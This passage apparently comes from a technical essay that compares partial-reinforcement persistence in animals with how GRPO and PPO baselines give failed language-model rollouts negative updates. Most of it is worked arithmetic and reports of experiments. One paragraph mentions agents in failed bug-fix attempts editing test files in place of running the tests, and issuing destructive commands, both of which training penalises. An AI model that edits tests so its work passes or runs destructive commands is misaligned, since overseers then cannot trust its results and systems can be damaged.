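Here B₀ is the rate of responding before extinction, B_t is the rate after t sessions without reward, and r is the number of rewards per hour during training. The constant c stands for the effect of ending the connection between response and reward, and d × r for the effect of the changed situation. Dividing by r^b makes a frequently rewarded response more resistant to both. With illustrative values of 1 for c, 0.01 for d and 0.5 for b, the equation gives these results:

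| Rewards per hour in training | Responding left after four sessions |
|---|---|
| 25 | 10% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 400 | 10% |
| 900 | 5% |

Reducing the rate of reward from 900 to 100 makes the response more persistent, as in the PREE, but reducing the rate further to 25 makes the response less persistent. The theory can therefore predict both the PREE and its reverse. It doesn't require nonreward to be aversive or even memorable, since an unrewarded response affects the result only by changing r.

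The arousal model and momentum theory come closest to the plain nonreward described in the argument. But neither supports the fourth premise, because both allow nonreward to be neutral but don't require it to be. In momentum theory, persistence depends on the rate of reward, which a mild punishment on the unrewarded trials would not change. In the arousal model, persistence depends on how surprising the end of reward is, which a punishment need not change either.

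### Animals and people with two schedules

Lowe and colleagues compare two experiments that gave each subject both schedules and had similar designs but opposite results. In the first, by Kruse and Overmier, a clicker or a tone signaled which of two levers a rat should press. The levers appeared three seconds later, on either side of the food box, and the rat had to make ten correct presses in a row. This always earned food after one sound, but only half the time after the other. In extinction, the rats persisted longer with the partially rewarded choice.

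In the second experiment, Frode Svartdal showed people one of two colours and then a sequence of two button presses. After 0.7 seconds, they had to respond with the opposite sequence, whatever the colour. Their reward was feedback that they were correct, which they got more often after one colour than the other. People who had only one schedule showed the ordinary PREE. Among people who had both, responding was more persistent after the colour that had been rewarded more often. Svartdal suggested that each schedule pulls persistence under the other toward its own level, but the mechanism is unclear.

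Lowe and colleagues attribute the difference to what subjects do when they expect no reward. Kruse and Overmier's rats learned to press the partial schedule's lever when they expected that food might not come. In extinction, they came to expect no food after either sound, which prompted them to press that lever. It was correct only after the partially rewarded sound, so correct pressing lasted longer on the partial schedule. In Svartdal's experiment, both colours required the same kind of answer, so expecting no reward supported the correct answer after both, and the colour rewarded more often kept its advantage.

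A computer model built on this idea reproduced both results. This is only modest support, because Lowe and colleagues chose these two experiments to reconcile them, and the experiments differ in species and reward. If the explanation is right, some of the "persistence" in the rat experiment reflects which lever the rats chose. A rat that kept pressing but switched to the wrong lever would count as giving up the continuously rewarded response.

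Kruse and Overmier presumed that the expectation controlling the partial lever was anticipatory frustration. Lowe and colleagues' explanation doesn't require frustration. The rat only has to distinguish expecting no food from expecting food, so the nonreward could be unpleasant or merely noticeable.

### Dopamine neurons that respond to omission

Ishino, Kamada and colleagues (2023), in *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward*, studied the dopamine neurons that become more active after an omission. They recorded from the midbrain of seven rats that worked for sweetened water. A rat started each trial by pushing a lever, which released one of three odours signalling a 100%, 50% or 0% chance of water. Any water came shortly after the rat pulled the lever back.

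Of 36 neurons firmly identified as dopamine neurons, 16 responded more to water than to its omission after the 50% odour, as expected under the prediction-error account. Another 15 responded more to the omission. These neurons fired more when the omission was unexpected than when the 0% odour had already signalled it, and their activity fell when the rat got an unexpected reward. Of 150 other cells that were probably dopamine neurons, 65 responded more to water and 63 responded more to its omission.

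The more strongly some of these neurons fired after an omission, the sooner the rat pushed the lever to start the next trial. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.34 in one example neuron, and many individual neurons did not show it. The experiment that stimulated dopamine fibres with light is better evidence that the signal contributes to persistence, because the correlation could arise if eagerness both increased the firing and made the rat move faster.

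But these neurons were most often active after the 0% odour, and the rat was slower to pull the lever when they fired more, so the signal doesn't simply make the rat repeat what has just failed. When Ishino and colleagues stopped all water after the 50% cue for three to six days, the rats became slower to pull on those trials and quicker to move on to the next one. This was a good strategy because water still came after the 100% cue. The rats persisted at the task as a whole but spent less effort on trials that were likely to fail.

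The experiment did not compare rats trained on a partial schedule with rats trained on a continuous one, so it can't show that these neurons cause the PREE. Green and colleagues note that the neurons' response to omission appears after some training with partial reinforcement, which fits Amsel's idea of counterconditioning. This finding would also fit a theory in which the animal learns, without any emotion, that another attempt may succeed. The recordings are evidence that the brain's response to a missing reward includes more than the drop in ordinary dopamine neurons' activity.

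### Shock and salt water on some of the trials

The most direct test of the fourth premise is to punish animals on some of their training trials and see whether they become persistent. Brown and Wagner did this in 1964 with rats that found food at the end of an alley on every run but also got an electric shock on a random half of the runs. According to *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?*, these rats resisted extinction more than rats that had received only food.

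Theories based on the rate of food do not predict this result. Both groups had food on every run, so its disappearance should have been equally easy to notice. Amsel's theory can explain the result if the fear of shock resembles anticipatory frustration. The rat learns to run while it expects something unpleasant, so it keeps running later when the unpleasant thing is an empty goal box. The shocked rats may instead have run more in extinction because the shocks had stopped. Rats in Estes's experiments also responded more once the shocks ended.

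Brown and Wagner's other comparison helps decide between these explanations. Rats that had been through unrewarded runs were also more persistent when every run later brought shock along with food. Relief from shock can't explain that, because these rats had not been shocked in training. Since persistence transferred in both directions, the rats seem to have treated shock and nonreward as alike in some way that affects persistence. The obvious similarity is that both are unpleasant, but a theory like Capaldi's could also explain the transfer by a similarity between the memories of shock and nonreward.

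The size of the effect varies. Chen and Amsel cite work by Rosellini and Seligman in which shock during runway training raised resistance to extinction only marginally, whether or not the rats could escape it. Stronger shock doesn't always produce more persistence. In one runway experiment with shock on half of the training trials, rats shocked at 150 volts resisted extinction more than rats shocked at 175 volts. This makes sense if the animal has to keep running through the punishment to learn from it. These results leave open whether punishment ever produces as much persistence as nonreward does.

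The toad experiments show what happens when the punishment is too strong. Male toads, dehydrated to about 80% of their normal weight, crossed a runway to reach a pool. In a preliminary experiment, toads gained weight in pure water, stayed about the same in a moderately salty solution and lost weight in a very salty one. The experimenters could therefore replace the water reward with a roughly neutral solution or an aversive one.

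In the main experiment, three groups of eight toads had one trial a day for 22 days. One group always found pure water. The other two found water on half of the days. On the remaining days, one of them found the neutral solution and the other found the very salty solution. Ten days of extinction followed, in which no toad could reach the liquid.

The group that sometimes got the neutral solution stopped running at about the same rate as the group that always got water, so there was neither a PREE nor the reversed PREE that earlier toads had shown when they couldn't reach the water on unrewarded trials. The group that sometimes got the very salty solution never developed a running response, so it makes little sense to ask how persistent these toads were in extinction.

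Even the neutral solution, which was neither rewarding nor harmful, made the toads in that group run more slowly on the next trial than pure water did. It weakened the response, as a prediction-error rule would imply, but did not make the toads persistent. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* concludes that toads form habits whose strength follows the reward, and do not become frustrated when a reward is missing. That would fit Amsel's theory, under which an animal that can't be frustrated shouldn't show the PREE. But with eight toads in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and the paper acknowledges that other training conditions might still produce one.

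The shocked rats and the toads in very salty water differed in more than species and the severity of the treatment. Brown and Wagner gave their rats shock in addition to food, so the rats always had a reason to finish the run, whereas the toads got salt water in place of the reward. The experimenters also guided any toad that didn't reach the goal into it. Because a toad met the salt whether it ran or not, the salt is an imperfect example of punishment for running.

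Pineño (2004), in *Differential Effects of Nonreinforcement and Punishment in Humans*, also replaced the reward with something aversive. People learned about two cues that were each followed by a reward on only some trials. On the other trials, one cue led to a neutral outcome and the other to an aversive one. People responded strongly to the first cue, but their responding to the second was strongly suppressed. So under partial reinforcement, replacing a reward with an aversive outcome can have a very different effect from omitting the reward. This result concerns how strongly people responded after partial reinforcement, not how long they would have kept responding in extinction.

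As a general claim, the fourth premise is false. Brown and Wagner's rats became more persistent because of an event everyone would call aversive, and none of the main theories requires nonreward to be neutral. A weaker version could still be true, in which punishment prevents persistence if it suppresses the response so much that the animal stops finding the reward. An ordinary empty goal box clearly doesn't suppress a rat's running that much. A more informative test would be to give rats in a runway a mild shock only on the runs without food, strong enough to make them hesitate but not to stop them.

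## How a baseline gives a failed rollout a negative update

The argument's second premise is that PPO and GRPO push down the probability of a zero-reward rollout. Arithmetic on their formulas shows that this is true for most failures. But the size of the push depends on how often the model succeeds on the same prompt, and under GRPO some failures get no push.

### The GRPO advantage

The usual formula appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on training a model to reason. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and answer i has the advantage

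A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. The update uses the advantage where REINFORCE uses the raw reward, and every token of an answer has the same advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. DeepSeek used 32 questions in each training step, with a group of 16 answers for each question.

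If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages depend only on the share of the group that succeeded. Call this share p. The mean reward is then p, so a success lies 1 − p above the mean and a failure lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

and the standard deviation is its square root. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives

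- success: √((1 − p)/p)
- failure: −√(p/(1 − p))

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives this derivation and adds that the positive and negative advantages in a group sum to zero. In a group of eight rollouts with one success, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven failures has an advantage of −0.38.

The share of successes in a group is only an estimate of the model's pass rate. If the true pass rate is one half, about one in seven groups of eight rollouts will contain two successes or fewer. Each failure has an advantage of −0.58 in a group with exactly two successes and −1 in a group with four, although the model and the prompt are the same.

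Two common variants change the sizes. One subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The other, leave-one-out, compares each rollout with the mean of the others in its group. *Back to Basics* (2024) recommends the leave-one-out mean as a baseline for language models and compares it to a value function (a critic's prediction) without any parameters to train. For groups of eight, the three methods give these advantages, with the success first and the failure second:

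| Successes in the group | GRPO | Mean only | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.57 / −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.14 / −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none | 0 / none |

Leave-one-out advantages are always 8/7 of the mean-only ones, so the two methods differ only in scale. Some implementations divide by N − 1 instead of N when computing the standard deviation, as *SPPO* (2026) does. This makes the standard deviation slightly larger and would reduce 2.65 to 2.47.

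Dividing by the standard deviation makes more difference. It doubles the advantages in an evenly split group and roughly triples them when only one rollout differs from the rest. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the factor can reach ten in groups of 64 to 128. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the division gives extra weight to questions where the answers vary little in correctness. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) criticizes the division because it introduces a bias that depends on the current policy, whereas the leave-one-out advantage is unbiased. DeepSeek itself later dropped the division, and the advantage in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is the reward minus the group mean.

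In every column, a failure has a more negative advantage when more of its group succeeded. Under GRPO, a wrong answer to a problem that the model solves seven times in eight gets seven times as large a push as a wrong answer to one that it solves one time in eight. But groups with more successes also have fewer failures, so the total downward weight in a group of eight is 2.65 with either one success or seven, and 4 with four. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the general formula, N√(p(1 − p)), for the total upward or downward weight in a group of N rollouts with pass rate p. Both totals are greatest for prompts that the model passes half the time.

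### Scoring a failure as 0 or as −1

Some developers score a wrong answer as 0, which looks like nonreward, and others as −1, which looks like a penalty. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) lists both as typical. REINFORCE without a baseline discourages the sampled wrong answer only if the score is −1.

Under GRPO, scoring failures −1 instead of 0 has no effect on the advantages. If the group with one success gets +1 for the success and −1 for each of the seven failures, the mean is −0.75, so the success is 1.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.66 gives 2.65 and −0.38, as before. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) states the general rule that adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. Without the division, the new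 scores would double every advantage but wouldn't change any sign. A group of eight failures scored −1 each still produces no update, because every reward equals the group mean.

Reward labels alone don't determine whether a training run discourages failures. GRPO discourages a wrong answer exactly as much when the developer scores it 0 as when the developer scores it −1.

### Which parts of a failed rollout become less likely

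A negative advantage reverses the REINFORCE step. The model in the earlier example chooses among three one-token answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second answer is correct. If it draws the first and the advantage is −1, the step lowers that answer's score by 0.5 units and raises the other two by 0.3 and 0.2. The third answer also becomes more likely, although it is wrong. *EviRover* (2026), which trains agents to inspect images, describes this as suppressing the sampled action and moving its probability to the alternatives.

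A real rollout has thousands of tokens, and many of them may be good. An agent might find the right file, read it correctly and then make a mistake in the last line of its edit. GRPO gives the whole rollout one advantage, so the sensible early steps get the same negative weight as the mistake. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes this as a drawback of rollout-level advantages.

However, the other rollouts in the group offset some of this negative update. Suppose all eight rollouts begin by opening the same file, and four of them succeed. The four successes raise the probability of that step with a weight of 1 each, and the four failures lower it with the same weight, so it doesn't change. Because the advantages in a group always sum to zero, the updates cancel for any number of successes, provided that the shared step has the same weight in every rollout. GRPO lowers the probability of whatever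 the failures did more often than the successes. *FlashREINFORCE* trains on one rollout per prompt and notes that it therefore lacks this cancellation within a prompt.

The equal-weight condition matters for agents because their rollouts differ in length. Suppose four successes have 1,000 tokens each and four failures have 3,000. If the developer averages the loss over all the tokens in the group, every token has the same weight, so the pushes on the shared first step still cancel. But the failures carry three times the total weight of the successes because they have three times as many tokens. *EviRover* shows that such an imbalance arises whenever a rollout's length is correlated with its advantage, and it lists repeated inspection and unsuccessful attempts among the causes of long rollouts. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* averages within each rollout first. The totals then balance,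 but each token in a long failure gets only a third of the push that a token in a 1,000-token failure would get. The shared first step becomes more likely, because the short successes push it up three times as hard as the long failures push it down. How strongly training discourages an agent from continuing without success depends partly on how the developer averages the loss.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

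When all eight rollouts fail, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the failures contribute nothing to the update, as under rejection sampling. The standard deviation of the rewards is also zero, so many implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

All-fail groups are common on hard prompts. Plyusov and colleagues give the probability that a group contains both outcomes as 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the true pass rate. At a pass rate of 5%, all the rollouts fail in 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of 16, the size used in DeepSeek-R1. At a pass rate of 50%, they all fail in only one of every 256 groups of eight. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that on long tasks, all-fail groups dominate early in training and all-success groups dominate near the end.

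Many developers remove such groups. Li and Shi mention that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops prompts with uniform results, and *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that leaving these groups out of the loss stabilizes training. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a setup that stores only rollouts with nonzero advantages and runs an update once it has enough of them. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 filtered earlier, when they generated practice tasks for a general-purpose agent, and kept only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 tries.

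A group of answers that are all wrong can still change the model if the reward measures more than correctness. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the *DeepSeek-R1* report, was trained on the sum of a score for accuracy and a score for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. If eight answers are all wrong but four have the right format, those four have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so training makes four wrong answers more likely. The objective also penalizes drift from a reference model, even when all the advantages are zero, though DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001.

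Li and Shi use this deliberately so that agents that make phone calls or run commands can learn even when they never complete the task. They add a penalty for bad moves that a program can detect, such as a destructive command, and a credit for certain good ones. In a group of failed attempts to fix a bug, the attempts that edited the test files then score worse than those that ran the tests, and the update makes those edits less likely. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, their agents averaged 0.66 violations per episode, against 3.71 for agents trained on the outcome alone, and both had about the same low success rate. But when Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing never incurs a penalty.

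### PPO's learned baseline

PPO doesn't need a group, because its baseline is the critic's prediction. The critic makes a new prediction at every step, so different parts of one failed rollout can have different advantages.

Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug in three steps. The critic predicts a reward of 0.6 before each of the first two steps, then 0.1 before the third, after a bad edit. The tests fail and the reward is 0. One way to calculate the advantage is to subtract each prediction from the final reward (the full return). Another is to subtract each prediction from the next one, and the last prediction from the actual reward (one step ahead).

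| Step | Prediction before the step | Full-return advantage | One-step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the error message | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Makes a bad edit | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Submits the result | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The full-return method discourages reading the error message as strongly as it discourages the bad edit. The one-step method assigns most of the negative advantage to the edit and none to reading the message. Its three advantages add up to −0.6, the gap between the first prediction and the outcome. PPO implementations usually blend the two methods. With the mixing parameter in the standard formula set to 0.5, the advantages are −0.275, −0.55 and −0.1.

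With one-step advantages, part of a failed rollout can get a positive update. If the critic had predicted only 0.3 at the start, reading the error message would have raised the prediction to 0.6, and that step would have an advantage of +0.3. This can't happen with GRPO when correctness is the only reward, because every token of a failed rollout has the same negative or zero advantage.

PPO also has no exact counterpart to the all-fail group. If the critic predicts 0.05 on a very hard prompt, a failure has a full-return advantage of −0.05, whether or not the model succeeded on other attempts. The advantage would be zero only if the critic predicted exactly 0. The advantage is also only as accurate as the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.6 on a prompt the model almost never solves, each failure gets an advantage of −0.6, as if success had been likely.

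### Baselines taken over a whole batch

When every rollout on a prompt fails, those rollouts get a negative update if the baseline comes from the whole batch, which mixes rollouts on many prompts. Zhu and colleagues describe PPO and GRPO as normalizing rewards to a mean of zero in each batch. GRPO as DeepSeek defines it normalizes rewards separately within each prompt's group of rollouts, which also gives the batch a mean of zero. However, a batch can have a mean of zero even if its individual groups do not.

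Suppose a batch contains a hard prompt, with no successes in eight rollouts, and an easier one, with six in eight. The mean reward over all 16 rollouts is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each success has an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77, including all eight failures on the hard prompt. If each prompt's rollouts were normalized separately, the failures on the hard prompt would have an advantage of 0 and the two on the easier prompt −1.73.

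With batch normalization, the size of the push no longer depends on the chance of success on that prompt, so the model gets the same push for failing a task it has never solved as for failing one it usually solves. For an animal, this would be like judging an empty goal box by the average amount of food across all the runways in the building. Normalizing PPO's advantages over a batch can have a similar effect. If the average advantage in the batch is +0.1, subtracting it changes the advantage of a failure that the critic predicted perfectly from 0 to −0.1.

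### Limits on negative updates in practice

Developers usually limit negative updates, because lowering probabilities can make training unstable. PPO and GRPO do this by clipping, which compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. At the common setting of 0.2, the update stops lowering a failed token's probability once it has fallen by a fifth, for example from 0.50 to 0.40. DeepSeek used a setting of 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. This put the lower bound on the ratio of the two probabilities at 1 minus 10, or −9. The ratio can't be negative, so clipping never stopped a failed answer from becoming less likely.

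The risk is greatest when the rollouts come from an older version of the model. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that very unlikely tokens with negative advantages were an early warning of collapse. Training collapsed when looser clipping let the ratio fall to zero, and removing only those unlikely tokens didn't prevent it. The paper attributes the collapse to the tokens that come after them, which can still get large updates even though the current model would almost never reach that point in the text.

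The DeepSeek-V3.2 report deals with this problem by masking, which means leaving a rollout out of the update. It masks a rollout only if its advantage is negative and the current model has drifted too far from the version that wrote it. Successes stay in even when the model has drifted just as far. The report argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes but can be misled by those of a very different version, and says that masking stabilized some unstable training runs. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on the ROME model, masks tokens whose probabilities differ too much, in successes as well as failures. It also discards rollouts whose rewards seem unreliable and samples new ones.

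*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), on training agents to do research with search tools, has a rule that bears more directly on persistence. If a rollout fails only because it reached the limit on tokens or turns, the developers leave it out of the loss but still count it in the group's mean. Suppose a group of eight has two successes, four wrong answers and two rollouts that ran out of turns with a reward of 0. The successes have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, but the two that ran out of turns contribute nothing to the loss. An agent trained this way gets a negative update for stopping with a wrong answer but none for carrying on until the limit. The developers introduced the rule to keep training stable, and whether it makes agents more persistent would need to be tested.

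Moonshot AI trained its research agent mainly with REINFORCE and a reward for the outcome, according to the company's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025). A secondary account, ThakiCloud's *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher*, adds that the training limited negative samples to prevent entropy collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety.

Other methods reduce negative updates without removing them. *FlashREINFORCE* ranks the tokens of a failed rollout by how uncertain the model was when it generated them and keeps only a chosen fraction, starting with the most uncertain. If the fraction is 0, failed rollouts are excluded from the update, as in rejection sampling. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* caps the penalty on one kind of negative example. When seven of eight ordinary rollouts are correct, this example gets −0.38, while an ordinary failure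 gets −2.65.

Plyusov and colleagues multiply all the advantages in a group by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the share of successes and γ is a setting. If γ is 1, a failure has an advantage of −0.33 when one rollout in eight succeeds, −0.50 when four do and −0.33 again when seven do, so failures on easy prompts no longer have the largest negative advantage. They did this mainly to protect rare correct solutions. The share of mathematics problems that a seven-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 64.1% to 70.3%.

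These exceptions mean the second premise needs rewording. Under GRPO, a failed rollout gets a negative update if at least one other rollout in its group succeeded and the developer hasn't masked the failed one. Under PPO, it gets a negative update at the steps where the critic's prediction was too high.

### Comparison with an omitted reward

In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the prediction error on an omitted reward is minus the animal's expectation. Some methods give a failed rollout an advantage of the same size. Under PPO, the full-return advantage of a failure is minus the critic's prediction. Under leave-one-out, it is minus the success rate of the other rollouts, which averages to the pass rate. For example, if a rat expects food half the time and a model passes a prompt half the time, the rat's prediction error and the model's advantage are both −0.5, on average, when there is no reward.

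The standard GRPO advantage follows the same order but on a different scale. In a group of eight with one, four or seven successes, a failure has an advantage of −0.38, −1 or −2.65, while the prediction error for the same expectations is −0.125, −0.5 or −0.875. A prediction error on a reward of 1 can't exceed 1 in size if the expectation stays between 0 and 1. Under GRPO, the only failure in a group of 16 has an advantage of −3.87, and in a larger group it would be even more negative.

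A partially rewarded rat's expectation of food also falls after it finds an empty goal box, so a negative update alone does not distinguish the model from the rat. A group in which every rollout fails corresponds to an animal that expects no food and gets none, and in both cases the change is zero. The comparison no longer holds with a batch-wide baseline, which gives a negative update even on tasks where the model has never succeeded.

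But the prediction error changes the rat's expectation, while the advantage changes the probability of the response. Over many samples, subtracting a baseline may leave the average update unchanged, so a negative advantage on one failed rollout doesn't mean the behaviour becomes less likely overall. A rat runs in much the same way whether or not the box holds food. Similarly, if a model wrote the same answer eight times and the checker passed four of them at random, the positive and negative GRPO advantages would cancel and the answer would be no less likely than before.

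The baselines also differ in whether they depend on earlier rollouts. GRPO calculates a new baseline from each group, so if a prompt suddenly became impossible, the next group would have a mean of 0 and produce no update, however often the model had succeeded before. PPO's critic learns from earlier rollouts, so its predictions take time to fall. A critic that predicted 0.5 and corrected a fifth of its error after each failure would give the next three failures advantages of −0.5, −0.4 and −0.32. The Rescorla–Wagner model gives the same prediction errors for a rat on a 50% schedule in the first three runs of extinction.

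## When subtracting a baseline changes what is learned

On average over all the rollouts the model might produce, a wrong answer loses the same amount of probability with or without a baseline, provided the rollouts come from the current model. This holds even though GRPO usually gives a failed rollout a negative update and REINFORCE without a baseline gives it none, because an update on one rollout also shifts the probability of every other answer. Real training uses a limited number of samples, some of them old, so the baseline can still affect what the model learns.

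### Why the average update does not depend on the baseline

Suppose the baseline is a number b that doesn't depend on which answer the model draws. Subtracting it from the reward changes the average update by −b times the average of ∇log π(y|x). That average is zero:

Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the same identity as the derivation of REINFORCE. The last step holds because the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1, whatever the model's parameters are. Since b times zero is zero, every value of b gives the same average update.

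For example, suppose a prompt has three possible one-token answers. A is correct and has a probability of 0.2, while B and C are wrong and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The raw scores behind these probabilities are called logits. Without a baseline, the logits change only when the model draws A, by +0.8 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.3 for C. The model draws A a fifth of the time, so the average changes are +0.16, −0.10 and −0.06.

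With a baseline of 0.2, every draw has an effect:

| Answer drawn | Probability | Advantage | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.64 | −0.40 | −0.24 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.04 | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.04 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Average | | | +0.16 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

A draw of B now lowers B's logit, but a draw of C raises it, and a draw of A lowers it by less than before. These differences cancel exactly.

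B loses ground even without a baseline because rewarding A takes probability from B and C. The average change in the logit of answer y works out as

π(y|x) × (reward of y − average reward)

For B this is 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.10. The average reward appears in the formula even when the algorithm subtracts no baseline, so it acts as an implicit one. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) derives a general formula for samples of any age, of which this is a special case.

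More extreme baselines give the same average changes (+0.16, −0.10 and −0.06) but different advantages and variance. Variance here measures how far single updates scatter around their average, summed over the three logits.

| Baseline | Advantage of A | Advantage of B or C | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2 | +1 | 1.169 |
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.157 |
| 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 | 0.103 |
| 0.32 | +0.68 | −0.32 | 0.095 |
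| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.385 |

With a baseline of −1, the update reinforces whichever answer the model draws, even a wrong one, while a baseline of 1 makes the model learn only from its failures. B's logit falls by 0.10 on average in both cases, so the sign of the update on one rollout doesn't show whether that answer is becoming more or less likely overall.

On average, the negative updates on failures also point in the same direction as the positive updates on successes. With a baseline of 0.2, the successful draws of A contribute +0.128, −0.08 and −0.048 to the average changes. The failed draws of B and C together contribute +0.032, −0.02 and −0.012, which is a quarter as much in the same proportions. If the developer discarded all the failures, the average step would shrink by a fifth but keep the same direction.

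The Roth–Erev rule, which only adds up past rewards, works similarly. If the totals for A, B and C are 20, 50 and 30, one trial changes their probabilities by about +0.16, −0.10 and −0.06 percentage points on average. A rule that ignores failures can therefore make a failing behaviour rarer, as long as another behaviour succeeds.

If no answer earns a reward, the average change is zero, even if the baseline is positive. Suppose a PPO critic still predicts 0.5 on this prompt after the checker starts rejecting every answer. Each rollout then has an advantage of −0.5, so the update makes the answer the model drew less likely. But each answer also becomes more likely when the model draws one of the others, and on average these increases and decreases cancel for all three answers.

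### Conditions for the result

The proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer. GRPO's group mean doesn't meet this condition because it includes the rollout's own reward. In a group of eight, this reduces the average step to seven-eighths of its size without changing its direction. The leave-one-out mean excludes that reward, so it meets the condition. PPO's critic also meets it if its prediction depends only on the prompt and the tokens so far. However, one-step advantages replace the outcome with the critic's next prediction, so errors in that prediction can change the average update.

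If rewards are pass or fail, dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, preserves the direction of the average step on any one prompt. But the division gives extra weight to prompts with very low or very high pass rates, and because all prompts share the same parameters, this can change the direction of the combined step.

The result can also fail when the developer leaves out some updates. Discarding only one kind of failure changes the direction of the step, whereas discarding every failure just shortens it. Suppose C stands for a rollout that ran out of turns, and the developer excludes such rollouts from the loss but counts them in the mean, as in *SynPlanResearch-R1*. With a baseline of 0.2, the average logit changes become +0.148, −0.130 and −0.018. Running out of turns still becomes less likely, but its logit falls less than a third as much as before. Clipping has a similar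 effect if it stops only some updates.

Finally, the proof covers only a single small step. After that step, the model draws its next samples from a slightly different policy, so a lucky or unlucky early draw can influence which answers it tries later. Two methods that take the same average step from any given policy can therefore end up with different policies.

### Committing too early

Researchers have studied this mostly in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms, and gets the chosen arm's reward. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) asked whether baselines matter only because they change the variance. They first calculated the baseline that minimizes the variance, which is about 0.32 in the three-answer example. Moving the baseline up or down from there by the same amount raises the variance equally, so they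 could compare a high baseline with a low one that had the same average update and variance.

Chung and colleagues' main example had three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. At first, the learner had a 0.6% chance of choosing the best arm, 12% the second and 88% the worst. It used the natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that, for this kind of policy, divides the step on a sampled arm by that arm's probability. They ran the learner fifteen times with each baseline.

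When the baseline was half a unit below the minimum-variance value, the learner quickly settled on a single arm, which in some runs was the arm worth 0.7. When the baseline was half a unit above, all fifteen runs ended at the best arm, although they could take longer. The minimum-variance baseline itself led some runs to the wrong arm. The average reward under the current policy, which a PPO critic is trained to predict, led every run to the best arm.

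This happens because the baseline determines how the learner responds to a mediocre draw. If the baseline is 0.5, drawing the arm worth 0.7 gives an advantage of +0.2, which makes the learner more likely to draw it again and less likely to discover the better arm. If the baseline is 0.85, the same draw has an advantage of −0.15 and makes both other arms more likely. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour committal and the second non-committal. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards makes the best arm more likely after every draw. They prove that in this example such a baseline leads to the best arm with probability 1, despite its higher variance.

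A learner can commit to the worse arm of a two-armed problem when the baseline is too low. In one test, the better arm gave a reward of 1 and the worse arm 0, but the baseline was −1. Both arms therefore had positive advantages, and drawing either one made it more likely to be drawn again. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, the learner converged on the worse arm in 5% of runs with the smallest step size, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this.

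These percentages don't apply to language models trained with rewards of 1 and 0. A group mean lies between 0 and 1, and without a baseline a failed rollout has no effect, so neither method reinforces a wrong answer as the baseline of −1 does. Reinforcing wrong answers is a more realistic risk when they can earn partial credit, as they could in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Without a baseline, a well-formatted wrong answer would become more likely each time the model produced it.

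Chung and colleagues found the same pattern in a longer task, a grid of four rooms. Goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 lay in the rooms next to the start, and a goal worth 1 lay in the farthest room. With lower baselines, the learner's behaviour became predictable sooner, and the learner often settled on a policy that earned less than the best goal. With the lowest baseline, it got stuck on a policy that reached no goal before time ran out. With higher baselines, it earned more, but its policy stayed too random to collect the full reward. In this task, making an action less likely when its return fell below the baseline helped the learner keep exploring.

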